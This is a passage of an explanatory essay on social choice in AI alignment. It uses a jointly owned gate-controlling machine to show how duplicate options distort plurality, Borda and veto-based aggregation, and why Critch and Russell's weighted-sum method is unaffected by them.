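Duplicates can change the outcome under some ways of combining preferences. Suppose seven neighbours buy shares in the machine, bringing the total to nine owners. None of the neighbours wants to write down probabilities, so all the owners vote each evening. Five want the gate open and four want it shut, so it opens. Then the engineer fits a two-speed motor and replaces "open" on the ballot with "open fast" and "open slowly". Of the five who want the gate open, three vote for fast and two for slowly. Under plurality voting, where the action with the most votes wins, "shut"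 now wins with four votes, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether the gate should be open.

Other rules can produce the opposite error. In a Borda count, voters rank the actions, and with three on the ballot each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Suppose five people now want the gate shut, four want it open, and all nine prefer fast opening to slow. With only "open" and "shut" on the ballot, "shut" wins by five points to four. Replacing "open" with "open fast" and "open slowly" makes opening win, because "open fast" gets 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13 points, while "shut" gets 5 × 2 = 10 and "open slowly" gets 4.

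Voting rules that avoid both results are called independent of clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains that Tideman (1987) calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one of them never changes whether a given outsider wins, or whether some member of the group wins. Plurality and Borda fail this test, but ranked pairs, which starts by comparing candidates two at a time, passes it. In the first vote above, each way of opening the gate beats "shut" by five votes to four, so the gate opens under ranked pairs.

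Switching to such a rule would help the nine owners only if the options are true clones. Suppose one voter believes that a fast flow will wash away the bank, so she ranks "open slowly" first, "shut" second and "open fast" third. The two speeds are then not clones, because she ranks "shut" between them, and listing both may change the winner under any sensible rule. Whoever writes the ballot can't tell whether a new label is a duplicate without knowing what every voter expects it to do.

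The same problem affects the training of language models. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two responses, then fit scores so that a higher-scoring response is more likely to win a comparison. According to *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025), standard methods of this kind implicitly use a Borda count, and responses are easy to copy with slight changes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how adding near-duplicates can change both the scores of individual responses and the total probability that the trained model gives to the whole group. Two gate commands that differ only by a space are near-duplicates if the list contains texts, but a single action if it contains tool calls.

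### Why a weighted sum ignores duplicates

Critch and Russell's method doesn't have this weakness. Any policy for the longer list can be turned into one for the shorter list by adding the probabilities it gives to "open fast" and "open slowly" and assigning the total to "open". If every principal believes that the two labels have the same effects, each of them values the new policy exactly as much as the original. (If the original policy's later behavior depends on which label it used, the label only serves as a coin toss, and the method already allows coin tosses.) Conversely, any policy for the shorter list can be turned into one for the longer list by replacing "open" with "open fast".

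The two lists therefore offer the same combinations of expected utilities. In the cake example, the three ways to divide a red cake give Alice and Bob (30, 0), (20, 20) or (0, 30). If the robot could split the cake with either its left hand or its right, (20, 20) would have two labels, but there would be no new point. In Critch and Russell's proof, the expected utilities of all policies are points that fill a polygon, and the Pareto-optimal ones lie on its edge, which doesn't move when an existing point gets a second label.

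Duplicates can still affect how the machine breaks ties. If "open" and "shut" score the same and the machine picks a label at random, the gate opens half the time. Adding a second label for opening raises that to two-thirds.

A weighted sum also has a weakness that voting lacks. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, note that doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total without changing which policy is best for that person. Someone who learned the farmer's preferences by watching her choices couldn't tell whether opening the gate was worth 10 to her or 20.

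Alamdari and colleagues have people vote on policies. There are infinitely many policies, so they measure a set of them by its volume in a space whose coordinates are how often a policy takes each action in each state. One of their rules, the proportional veto core, lets any group of voters reject a share of the policies equal to the group's share of the voters. But the volume depends on how finely someone has divided up the actions.

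Suppose one owner always wants the gate open, the other always wants it shut, and every night is alike. With two labels, the policies form a line from never opening the gate to always opening it. Each owner can veto the half they like least, which leaves the middle policy of opening the gate on 50% of nights. If the engineer gives the motor a second speed, there are two labels for opening the gate and one for keeping it shut, and the policies form a triangle with a corner for each label. The share of the triangle in which the gate opens on at most a fraction *p* of nights is $p^2$, which is one half when *p* is about 0.71. The same veto rule now opens the gate on about 71% of nights.

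### When the lists themselves differ

Later work on machines with several principals has mostly assumed more agreement than Critch and Russell did. Alamdari and colleagues give everyone the same states, actions and transition probabilities, so differences in belief can appear only in people's rewards. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user of a shared language model a separate utility function but not a separate list of actions. Nobody seems to have published a version of the theorem for principals whose lists of actions or observations differ.

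The engineer first listed the codes 0 and 1 as actions, while the farmer listed an open gate and a shut gate. They can make their decision problems compatible by using the codes as actions and treating the gate's position as an observation. The farmer's utility can still depend on the gate, and she doesn't have to believe in the aquifer. But she now has to estimate how likely the gate is to open after a 1, and she had never paid attention to the codes until the night the motor froze.
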